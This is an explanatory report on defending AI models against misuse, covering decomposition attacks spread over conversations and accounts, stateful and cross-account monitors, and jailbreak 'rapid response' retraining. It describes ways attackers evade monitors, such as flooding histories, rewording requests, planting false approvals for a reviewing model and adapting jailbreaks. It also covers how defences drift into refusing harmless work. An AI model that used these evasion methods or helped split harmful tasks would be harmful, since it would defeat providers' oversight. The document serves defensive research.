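Some misuse leaves no harmful answer for a detector to find. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, asks them in separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere. A better output classifier would not help, because the provider would be willing to give each answer to any other user.

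The main defence is stateful monitoring, which combines evidence from several conversations or accounts. Late detection has an advantage here over any check during generation, because the evidence that would make the first answer suspicious appears only as the user collects later answers.

Attackers already work this way. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, using the company's Claude Code agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group divided its attacks into small tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A few of the break-in attempts had succeeded.

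### A recipe in five questions

Suppose a bakery's chatbot may answer customers' questions but must not give away the recipe for the bakery's famous ginger cake. Over a week, one customer asks five questions, each in a new conversation:

1. **Monday:** What are the ingredients? I have an allergy.
2. **Tuesday:** How much sugar, fat and starch is in 100 grams? I'm on a diet.
3. **Wednesday:** Why is the cake so moist? (The batter rests overnight.)
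4. **Thursday:** How hot is your oven? Mine burns everything.
5. **Friday:** How long does the cake bake? I'd like to collect one while it's warm.

The bakery would answer any one of these questions for any customer, but by Friday a competitor would have most of the recipe. A filter that checks each answer separately would find nothing to block all week. A monitor that keeps records of earlier conversations might detect the pattern by Wednesday or Thursday. No monitor could detect it on Monday, because the customer had not yet done anything unusual.

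Memory across conversations can show that someone has collected most of the recipe, but not why they want it. A keen home baker might ask the same five questions as someone planning to misuse the answers.

### The case for monitoring users

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers have to track users because decomposition, or splitting a harmful task into separate requests, gives attackers real help and checks on single messages mostly miss it. The attacker in the paper has a weak model that refuses nothing and access to a strong model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model splits the task, sends the pieces to the strong model and assembles the answers. The benefit, which the paper calls misuse uplift, is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes this way minus the share the weak model completes alone.

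Existing tests were too easy or too harmless to measure uplift, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions to be more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these criteria. The answer key is based on agreement between models, so some answers may be wrong.

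When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the biology questions, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Decomposition had no such lead on models that refused less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it reached 82.0%, while the best jailbreak reached 88.7%. Decomposition is therefore most useful to an attacker when the model's other safeguards work well.

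The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of split-up questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Researchers have also tried classifying users instead of messages. The simplest method is to keep each user's most recent messages, but an attacker can push the incriminating ones out by asking many harmless questions. Their alternative is a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious messages, however old they are. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether to block the user, which adds one model call per request.

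In simulated histories of 10 to 400 messages, the buffer raised Llama 3 70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A much smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was better at reasoning about a set of messages, so today's much stronger models might gain more. Even with the buffer, mixing in harmless questions raised false positives considerably.

### A checklist for each user

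The buffer can miss misuse because it selects messages by how suspicious each one looks alone. The bakery's question about baking time, for example, might score no higher than a question about opening hours and so never enter the buffer.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, avoid this by recording what each user has obtained. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After each conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain. The marks for conversation *j* form a row of zeros and ones, *v<sub>j</sub>*, and the user's inventory is

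*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> OR *v*<sub>2</sub> OR … OR *v<sub>n</sub>*

A component stays in the inventory once any conversation has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of the components of any one attack. With the five parts of the cake recipe and a threshold of 80%, it would flag the customer after Thursday's answer. Repeated questions and small talk would not affect the result. The provider needs one model call per conversation, and the inventory takes up almost no storage.

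Isak and Dressman tested two kinds of harm, phishing and a homemade incendiary device, on nine recent models. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of the required components. The success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything in one message, 26% when they split the request across several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when they split it across separate conversations.

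They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. Magnet caught 75.0% of the harmful ones. A detector that judged each conversation alone caught 44.6%, and one that kept the 20 messages most similar to known attack components caught 72.0%. The published percentages fit a set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios:

| Detector | Harmful scenarios caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
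| Each conversation alone | 75 | 3 |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 |

There is strong evidence that memory helps, but the evidence that a checklist works better than a buffer comes from only five scenarios. Magnet, the checklist method, held up better when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, its detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the buffer's fell from 59% to 43%.

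Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. Ordinary users should trigger false alarms less often, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks as well as everyday chats. More fundamentally, Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken into components.

Researchers disagree about whether to monitor users' requests or the model's outputs. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) favours monitoring requests, arguing that the attacker's goal reaches the model through them and that no later record can contain more information about that goal. This is right in principle, but the attacker writes the requests and can disguise them.

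In Azarafrooz's experiment, a language model reworded attack messages so that each session looked like authorised work. After the rewording, a detector that read sessions one at a time caught 14 of 26 attacks, down from 26. A detector that read the whole history caught 13, down from 23, although the history fitted easily into the model's memory. A third, which read only the 50 highest-ranked messages, caught 19, down from 25. Giving a model more to read can therefore make an attack harder to spot among ordinary work.

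Isak and Dressman consider outputs harder to disguise than requests, because a working login page is the same whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. But Magnet has to wait for the model's answer, while a monitor that reads requests can act beforehand.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

An attacker can defeat both the buffer and the checklist by using a new account for each question. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, therefore group requests by content, whichever account they come from. Their monitor handles each request in five steps:

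1. A standard monitor scores the request and its conversation for suspiciousness, from 0 to 1.
2. Software turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
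5. A language model reviews the cluster's evidence if the new request looks fairly suspicious, or if the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

The second trigger in step 5 adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster. It starts a review if the total exceeds one threshold and at least *k* earlier conversations each score above another. Suppose the bakery's five questions come from five accounts and each scores 0.3, which is too low to attract attention. If the rule requires three earlier questions above 0.25 and a total above 0.8, the review starts on Thursday before the chatbot answers, so the competitor gets three parts of the recipe instead of five.

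Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with a standard monitor, and the rest waited for the language model's review.

For the test, the researchers built an attack in which a weaker model supervised GPT-5.2 agents, giving each one a disguised part of a hacking exercise. The supervisor could solve none of ten hard exercises alone, but solved 36.7% with ten agents. With 20 agents, the rate fell to 20%. The researchers then hid such attacks in harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents.

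| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses even one of its harmful requests. For the same share of attacks caught, grouping by content roughly halved the number of harmless conversations the monitor refused.

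These false positive rates are far too high for a large service. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 147,000 harmless ones. That service also has about 100,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a thousand times as many as in the harder test. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. But GPT-4.1 mini did all the judging, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes. On present evidence, the method is better suited to choosing cases for further automated review than to refusing requests.

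Six testers who could see all the monitor's scores and clusters attacked it for two months. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several clusters for each request. Some testers planted false approvals in the text that the reviewing model would read, and the monitor caught 82% of these 644 sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to detect, because testers reused variants of them under new accounts. It could therefore help search the log for reusable jailbreaks.

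### How much harm comes before the flag

A detection rate does not show whether a flag came in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timeliness with a harm window, which opens when an agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when the agent takes the action that completes the harmful goal. The monitor's first flag is early if it comes before the window, timed if it falls inside and late if it comes afterwards.

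In one example, a conversation of 72 messages, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. There would be no basis for flagging the conversation at message 1, and flagging it at message 71 could not recover the data.

The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the split-up tasks, but only 14% to 50% inside the window. Nearly all the other flags came before it.

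An early flag stops the harm, but Pramod and colleagues count it as a failure because it interrupts an agent that has done nothing harmful yet. The early flags they inspected often fell only on preparation. They also made copies of the conversations, changed so that the agent refused its first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors told to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, so they were partly reacting to how the request sounded. A provider that could not accept flagging 10% of harmless conversations would have to make its monitor less sensitive, and some of the early flags would then come late or not at all.

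The harm window works poorly for the bakery example. No answer before Friday is harmful in itself, so the window contains only Friday's answer, and a flag on Thursday counts as early. But on Thursday the bakery can still withhold something. When only the combination of answers is harmful, a better measure is how much of that combination the user already has when the flag comes. The benchmark also covers only single conversations, all written by one language model, so it does not measure how timely monitors are across accounts.

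To measure how early the stateful, cross-account monitor catches misuse, Brown and colleagues counted the attacker's harmful steps before the first flag. If no flag came, they used the full length of the attack. On their measure for the slowest detections, the count was 25.4 steps with the stateful monitor and 37.2 with the standard one. They report that the stateful monitor flags misuse before it reaches the most harmful stages, but an attacker can do a good deal of groundwork in 25 steps.

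Magnet has a built-in delay. At a threshold of 80%, it flags a user only once they have at least four-fifths of the components. A lower threshold would flag users when they have fewer components, but it would also flag more harmless people. How much it helps to stop a user at that point depends on what they are still missing. For example, a competent baker who lacked only the baking time could find it with two or three trial cakes.

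### Shared accounts

A business that builds a product on a provider's model may send thousands of customers' requests through one account, so a checklist for that account would combine pieces that different people asked for.

Suppose each harmless customer has a 5% chance of asking each of the five cake questions, independently of the others. The chance that one customer asks all five is about one in three million. If 100 customers share an account, the chance that they ask all five between them is 97%. A monitor that treated each account as one person would therefore flag almost every business with many customers.

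The same thing can happen to one person over several years, because Magnet's inventory never shrinks. Deleting old entries would protect long-standing customers, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

Providers can ask businesses to label each request by user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, using a scrambled version of the username or email address, which distinguishes users without identifying them. Businesses have a reason to comply, because if OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity from a business that sends no labels, it may temporarily cut off the whole organisation instead of one user. But the labels are only as reliable as the business that assigns them, and a dishonest business could invent a new user for every request.

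### Research teams

Twenty students on a baking course might ask about ginger cake in the same week, each from their own account. Grouping conversations by content would put them in one cluster, just as it would if one competitor were using twenty accounts. A security team testing its own company's systems can also look like a group of intruders, because their conversations have similar content.

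Azarafrooz included 14 harmless scenarios built to resemble attacks. The detector that read sessions one at a time wrongly flagged nine of them, the one that read the whole history flagged seven, and the one with the 50-message buffer flagged three. Using context from other sessions can therefore help avoid false flags as well as detect misuse. But three in 14 is still more than one in five, and with so few scenarios the true false-positive rate could be much higher or lower.

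If the students and the competitor send identical messages, the provider cannot tell them apart by reading more messages. It could instead vet research teams in advance, as Anthropic does for some customers, or question them before restricting their accounts.

### One user with many identities

In the largest published case, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Many of the prompts looked ordinary, and the pattern appeared only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

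Anthropic linked the accounts partly through evidence outside the conversations, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data attached to requests. Such evidence is harder to disguise than the wording of a prompt, but it did not make detection quick. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that campaign alone produced over 13 million exchanges. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed requests used for copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

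Using extra identities also makes an attack harder. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that each identity takes time to set up and may need its own payment method or verification, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. Stricter identity checks would add to the difficulty, mostly for attackers who need thousands of accounts. They would do little against five friends who each ask the bakery one question, using their own accounts and bank cards.

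## Using a few detected jailbreaks to block later ones

A provider can use a harmful answer in its log to help prevent later ones. It finds the message that produced the answer, labels it a jailbreak and retrains the input classifier with it. The classifier can then block similar messages before the main model writes anything. Unlike an account ban, blocking the jailbreak stops everyone who uses it, including an attacker who opens a new account.

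After detecting a jailbreak from its output, a provider can retrain an input classifier to block later attempts. A user's message is complete when it arrives, so the classifier has to judge it only once and the answer can stream as usual. Judging outputs and retraining are slow, but they happen in the background. Blocking later attempts is difficult because the provider may have seen only one or two examples of a new jailbreak, while attackers can reword it as often as they like.

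Peng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 and called it rapid response. They studied how well a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of them, rather than trying to build a defence that resists every attack. At the time, people had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of their release.

### The benchmark

RapidResponseBench tests defences against six families of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each family has a familiar version and an altered version. The defence learns from successful examples of the familiar version, and the benchmark then measures how often new attempts with both versions succeed. The altered version represents an attacker who modifies a known method to get past an updated defence.

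The researchers ran the attacks on three sets of 100 harmful requests, one to produce the examples, one for the familiar test and one for the altered test. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence could not do well just by memorising requests.

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as its input classifier. A classifier that blocked every message would stop every jailbreak, so the researchers also sent harmless messages from WildChat and counted how many the system refused.

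### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

All the defences in the benchmark rely on jailbreak proliferation, which means generating many variants of an observed jailbreak to use as training data. Automated red-teaming also uses a model to write attacks, but it aims to find new kinds of attack rather than variants of a known one.

Suppose a customer gets the bakery's chatbot to reveal the ginger cake recipe by claiming to be a food inspector. A classifier trained on that one message might learn to block messages that mention "ginger" or "inspector", or long messages in general. Proliferation would add messages in which the same supposed inspector demands the supplier's prices, the alarm code or an employee's home address. Every message then makes the same false claim of authority but asks for something different, so the classifier is more likely to learn to block messages that make that claim.

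Peng and colleagues gave a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new message that applied it to the new request. They generated 1,000 variants for each jailbreak family, spread evenly across different kinds of harmful request.

Many variants did not make the request they were meant to make. One that should have asked for a bomb asked for a device to warn a neighbourhood of an emergency. The training data contained about 1,000 variants per family, which suggests that the researchers left such failures in, labelled as jailbreaks.

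They compared five ways of using the variants:

1. Regular expressions are search patterns that match particular pieces of text. A language model writes a pattern for each jailbreak and variant, and has up to five tries to match it without also matching known harmless messages. The system blocks any message that matches a pattern.
2. A fine-tuned guard is Llama Guard 2 after further training on the jailbreaks, their variants and an equal number of harmless messages.
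3. An embedding classifier is a simple statistical model that learns to tell jailbreaks from harmless messages by their embeddings.
4. A few-shot guard is Llama Guard 2 without further training. For each new message, the system finds the five most similar jailbreaks or variants and gives them to the guard as examples.
5. A defence prompt is a short reminder that the system adds to the user's message. A language model writes it and revises it until the main model refuses the jailbreak but still answers a harmless message.

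### Results after one example

The fine-tuned guard worked best. After the researchers had observed one example from each family, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered ones more than 15-fold, averaged over the three models. If 400 of every 1,000 attempts of each kind had succeeded before, fewer than two familiar ones and fewer than 27 altered ones would succeed afterward.

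The exact size of the larger reduction is uncertain. The familiar test had about 1,700 attempts, roughly 100 per family on each model. Even if all of them had originally succeeded, a 240-fold reduction would leave about seven successes, so a few more would have changed the ratio a great deal. The conclusion that one example can be enough to stop most repetitions of an attack doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

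Regular expressions also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example per family, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks. This is expected, since they match wording. A pattern that matches "food inspector" near "recipe" will miss a customer who claims to be from the council's hygiene team. More variants produce more patterns, but each pattern still covers only wording close to what it was written for.

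A fine-tuned guard can do better because it starts from a language model that already represents "inspector" and "hygiene officer" as similar. Training on many variants can teach it to recognise a claim of authority combined with a request for secrets, however the attacker words them. The embedding classifier also represents meaning, but it lost more of its effectiveness on altered attacks than either version of Llama Guard did. One likely reason is that its embedding model was small and the researchers did not train it further to recognise jailbreaks.

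Proliferation with 1,000 variants per family cut the average share of attacks that got past the fine-tuned guard from 12% to about 1.3%, across the familiar and altered tests combined. For the case without proliferation, the researchers added copies of the observed jailbreaks until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not their number.

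Regular expressions and the embedding classifier improved less with variants, which cut attack success rates by about half. Without variants, the defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned guard or regular expressions, but adding variants hardly improved it. The fine-tuned guard also did better when a stronger model wrote the variants. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest model, which had 405 billion parameters, than with the weakest, although it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

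All five defences refused more WildChat messages than the original system did, but the fine-tuned guard added very few refusals. The researchers set its threshold to refuse the same share of messages in the training data as before, which means it did not stop more attacks simply by becoming stricter. However, the guard was trained on harmless messages that also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues point out that this probably explains part of the good result.

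### Anthropic's test on human attacks

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of proliferation that was closer to real use. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues had organised and split them in half by date. It then trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Because the data is split by date, the classifier learns only from earlier attacks, as a real provider's would. The prompts also came from people trying to win money by breaking the system, whereas software produced the attacks in RapidResponseBench.

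Anthropic, however, could learn from thousands of prompts instead of one per family. The people who wrote the later prompts also weren't facing the updated classifier, so they had no reason to give up methods it would block, and many of their attacks probably resembled earlier ones. The test shows that retraining works well against attackers who keep using the same methods, but it provides less evidence about those who adapt to the change.

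Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic's plan allows 1 to 10 days for most adjustments of this kind. A more sophisticated attack may require a new type of defence, which takes weeks to months. The company chooses its response based partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it preserves, the cost of the repair, and the repair's effect on legitimate users. Whether these repair times are short enough depends on the harm.

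The new classifier also raised more false alarms on some material. On biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had become more likely to block general biology.

Anthropic expects repeated repairs to make its system more robust, because learning to block one category of jailbreak can also help against others. Sharma and colleagues had found signs of this with categories they left out of training. If this holds up, each late detection would help protect against other attacks as well as the one the provider caught.

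### Defences that update during use

Anthropic's procedure produces a new classifier that staff test before release. Some newer research systems instead update continuously as messages arrive. These systems differ in what triggers an update, particularly in whether the output must first be judged harmful or harmless.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a store of known jailbreaks and compares each new message with the three most similar ones. If the input check allows a message but the output check catches the answer, the message becomes a candidate for the store. The system started without stored knowledge, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts.

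GuardrailAgent detected all the attacks that used certain fixed templates, but only 70 to 77% of those from PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites its prompts. It therefore has some of the same trouble with new wording as regular expressions do. The researchers chose target models with weak safety training, such as GPT-3.5, so that the test would measure the guard and not the models.

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes the main model itself. After each answer, the system adds a special token and uses the model's internal state at that point to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. When it finds one, it trains the model to refuse that message, mixing in ordinary questions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

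The check added only 0.4% to the time needed to produce an answer. In one test with attacks hidden in images, the model learned to refuse the rest after fewer than ten examples, and no attack succeeded in the second half of the test. This result is weaker than it sounds because the test repeated one type of attack many times and counted as safe any answer that began with a standard refusal phrase.

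The researchers also tested a variant in which the detector and the main model shared parameters, so training the model to refuse also changed the detector. The detector then mistook more harmless conversations for jailbreaks, and the system trained the model to refuse those too. In one test, this raised the share of harmless messages refused to 10.7%. The full system avoids this by training only the layers after the detector, and it refused 2.3% of harmless messages in the same test.

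The detector does not have to catch most jailbreaks if an attacker keeps using the same method. Against one attack with very long prompts, the detector caught 18.2% of successful jailbreaks without further training during use, and 40% with it. The attack's success rate still fell from 94.3% to 1%. A few detections were enough because each one helped the model refuse the similar messages that followed.

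*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules instead of retraining. After an agent finishes a task, a language model judges everything the agent did. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a rule based on the case, describing the warning signs and the right response. Before later tasks, the system looks up the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

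Turning past attacks into rules worked better than storing the attacks themselves. In a test with the attack program AutoDAN-Turbo, 98% of attacks succeeded against an undefended model. Showing the model earlier successful attacks reduced this to 42.3%, and giving it rules drawn from those attacks reduced it to 28.1%. The rate fell to 17.8% when the system also grouped the rules into families, each with a general rule above the specific ones. A general rule can catch a variant that none of the specific rules mentions, much as a fine-tuned guard can recognise a reworded attack.

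AdaptiveGuard updates when a message looks unlike its training data, so it doesn't need a verdict on the output. Yang and colleagues tested it on ten types of attack. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although encoded messages and those in less common languages took longer. When the researchers trained one version on all ten types in sequence, it detected an average of 98 to 100% of each type, depending on how long they trained it.

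However, the researchers ran these updates only with jailbreaks that AdaptiveGuard had correctly flagged. In real use, it would also flag unusual harmless messages. Its published detection figures imply that it flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. For the service described earlier, with 10 million conversations a day, this would mean about 350,000 flags a day, nearly all of them false. Training the classifier to treat every flagged message as an attack would teach it to block unusual messages in general, so a provider would still need another way to confirm which messages were harmful.

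A refusal can also trigger an update to the defence. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a system in which a small model rewrites each message before the main model reads it. If the main model refuses, the system assumes the message was harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely for similar messages. Many attack programs fail several times before they succeed, so the defence can learn from those failures before the main model gives a harmful answer.

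An attacker who sends 50 nearly identical messages would push the rewriter in the same direction 50 times and might distort it. To prevent this, the researchers split each update into a part that points in the same direction as recent updates, *g*<sub>∥</sub>, and a part that does not, *g*<sub>⊥</sub>. They then apply

λ*g*<sub>∥</sub> + *g*<sub>⊥</sub>

Setting λ to 0.01 reduces the effect of the repeated part to a hundredth of the original and leaves the effect of anything new unchanged. In one test with Llama Guard as the judge, attacks succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 40% with a fixed rewriter and 23% with a rewriter that kept learning.

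| Defence | What starts an update | Verdict on the output needed? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | The output check catches an answer that the input check allowed | Yes | The store of known jailbreaks |
| Test-Time Immunization | The detector finds a jailbreak in the finished answer | Yes | The main model |
| Self-Evolving Defense | The judge finds harm in the finished task | Yes | The rules in the agent's instructions |
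| AdaptiveGuard | A message looks unusual | No | The input classifier |
| Prompt rewriter | The main model refuses | Only whether it refused | The rewriting model |

Like rapid response, the defences that need a verdict depend on late detection. At least one attack has to succeed before they learn anything, and they learn nothing from harmful answers that the detector misses. AdaptiveGuard and the prompt rewriter can learn earlier, from an unusual message or a refusal, but these are weaker evidence of an attack than a harmful answer. For example, if the main model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the rewriter may learn to cause more such refusals. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by repeatedly retraining the rewriter on ordinary questions as well.

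### Attackers who adapt to the update

An attacker whose jailbreak stops working can try to modify it until it works again. RapidResponseBench tests this only in part, because the researchers chose how to alter the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to the updated defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

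Attackers can also target a guard built on a language model. The original version of many-shot jailbreaking never got past the guard, so to include it in the benchmark, the researchers had to adapt it to mislead the input classifier as well as the main model.

Le and colleagues tested two adaptive attack programs. The programs sent requests to an agent and revised their prompts based on its responses, with a limit on the number of attempts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

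| Defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, fixed | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor, fixed | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Fixed defences gave little protection here, even though Llama Guard 3 had stopped nearly all the direct harmful requests in a test without adaptation. Attacks that still succeeded against the updating defence also took more rounds. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo needed a median of three rounds to break the undefended model. Against Self-Evolving Defense, it succeeded on ten requests, with a median of 11.5 rounds. The gains were smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On Kimi K3, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4%.

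To find out how much continued updating mattered, the researchers stopped updating the defence's rules after the first 100 requests in one test, while the attacker kept adapting. Over the whole test, 23.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with rules that kept changing. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early examples, but continued updating lowered the attacker's success rate further.

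These programs adapt to the agent's responses, but nobody designed them to exploit how the defence learns. Le and colleagues also expect their method to work less well against attacks that differ substantially from earlier ones, since the system may have no relevant rule. The weekly retrained classifier that Piet and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Attack methods are improving too. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that testers found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's January 2026 system, but still found narrower ones. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack method. Anthropic expects some attacks to get around this kind of repair entirely and require different protection.

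Rapid response can make attacks harder even when it does not stop them. Most people who use a published jailbreak did not invent it, and many could not repair it after an update. Skilled attackers can, but they need time to find a new version whenever the provider detects the old one.

### Mistakes in the training data

A defence that learns from its own verdicts can start blocking legitimate tasks when a verdict is wrong. In tests by Le and colleagues, some legitimate tasks included a step that would be suspicious on its own, and the judge marked the whole task as harmful. The system then wrote a rule based on that verdict, which blocked similar legitimate tasks. Agents completed slightly more of the harmless work when the researchers froze the rules than when the system kept learning from such tasks.

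According to *Rapid Poison*, a paper on the security of rapid response, an attacker can corrupt the training data so that the updated classifier blocks chosen harmless messages or lets some jailbreaks through.

Testing updates before release can catch some bad ones, whatever caused them, if the test examples did not come from recent traffic. Anthropic's one to two hours of evaluation leave time for such tests. A defence that changes after every message leaves no time for them unless its designers add a pause. Sangfor's system pauses for a person to confirm each new threat before it updates. Ming and colleagues report that, even with this step, the system needs far less staff time than the manual process it replaced, which took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

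### Growing refusals

Every update trains the classifier to block something new, and some harmless messages will resemble it. The WildChat test in RapidResponseBench is a weak check for these false positives, because WildChat's creators had filtered out inappropriate messages. The test therefore underrepresents the harmless questions that a classifier is most likely to confuse with harmful ones, such as a student's question about a virus.

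Tests on harder material found larger increases in false refusals. Self-Evolving Defense learned 14 rules from 11 harmful tasks, and when the researchers applied them to similar but harmless tasks, the refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. In Anthropic's test, a single update raised the false positive rate on biology questions by 3.6 percentage points. If ten updates each added as much, that rate would rise from 17.9% to almost 54%, while the rate for ordinary conversations might hardly change. A provider that monitors only its overall refusal rate could therefore miss a serious problem for biologists.

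Sangfor's system tries to prevent this by generating harmless examples along with the harmful ones. Each update uses about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. If a jailbreak relies on an unusual style of writing, the system also rewrites harmless requests in that style, so that the filter does not learn to block the style. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is about the same subject as the harmful ones. When the system learned to block help with gambling, for instance, its harmless examples included requests for material that discourages gambling.

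The system also runs the current filter on the new examples before training. A filter facing an unfamiliar threat tends to make mostly one kind of mistake, either missing harmful messages or blocking harmless ones, and the system adjusts the mix of training examples to correct this. Ming and colleagues report that the filter kept its general accuracy through six rounds of updates.

For the bakery, this would mean training the classifier on messages from real inspectors as well as false ones. A real inspector's request for the allergen records should pass, even though it starts much like the message from the customer who wanted the recipe. Anthropic proposes reducing its own false positives the same way, by adding harmless questions about advanced biology to the training data. It thinks this would probably work, but its 2025 report gives no results.

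## Acting against users after the fact, and the records this needs

Retraining a classifier blocks a method of getting harmful answers, but the person who used it can look for another. A provider can also act against the person by warning them, pausing or closing their account, or telling someone else, such as a parent or the police. These steps can limit how many more harmful answers the person gets, and a referral to the police might also stop them from using the ones they already have.

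### From a warning to the police

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 16, 2026) announced measures that interrupt people who look for abusive material and point them towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT first shows a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. A mistaken short pause does much less damage than a mistaken ban, so a provider can pause an account on weaker evidence.

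OpenAI is introducing similar steps for violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If it ends several of a user's chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the child's. Parents can talk to the child or lock away a weapon, which a provider can't do.

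Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day (Anthropic, 2026). That total includes people who broke the commercial terms or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so it doesn't measure how many users were dangerous.

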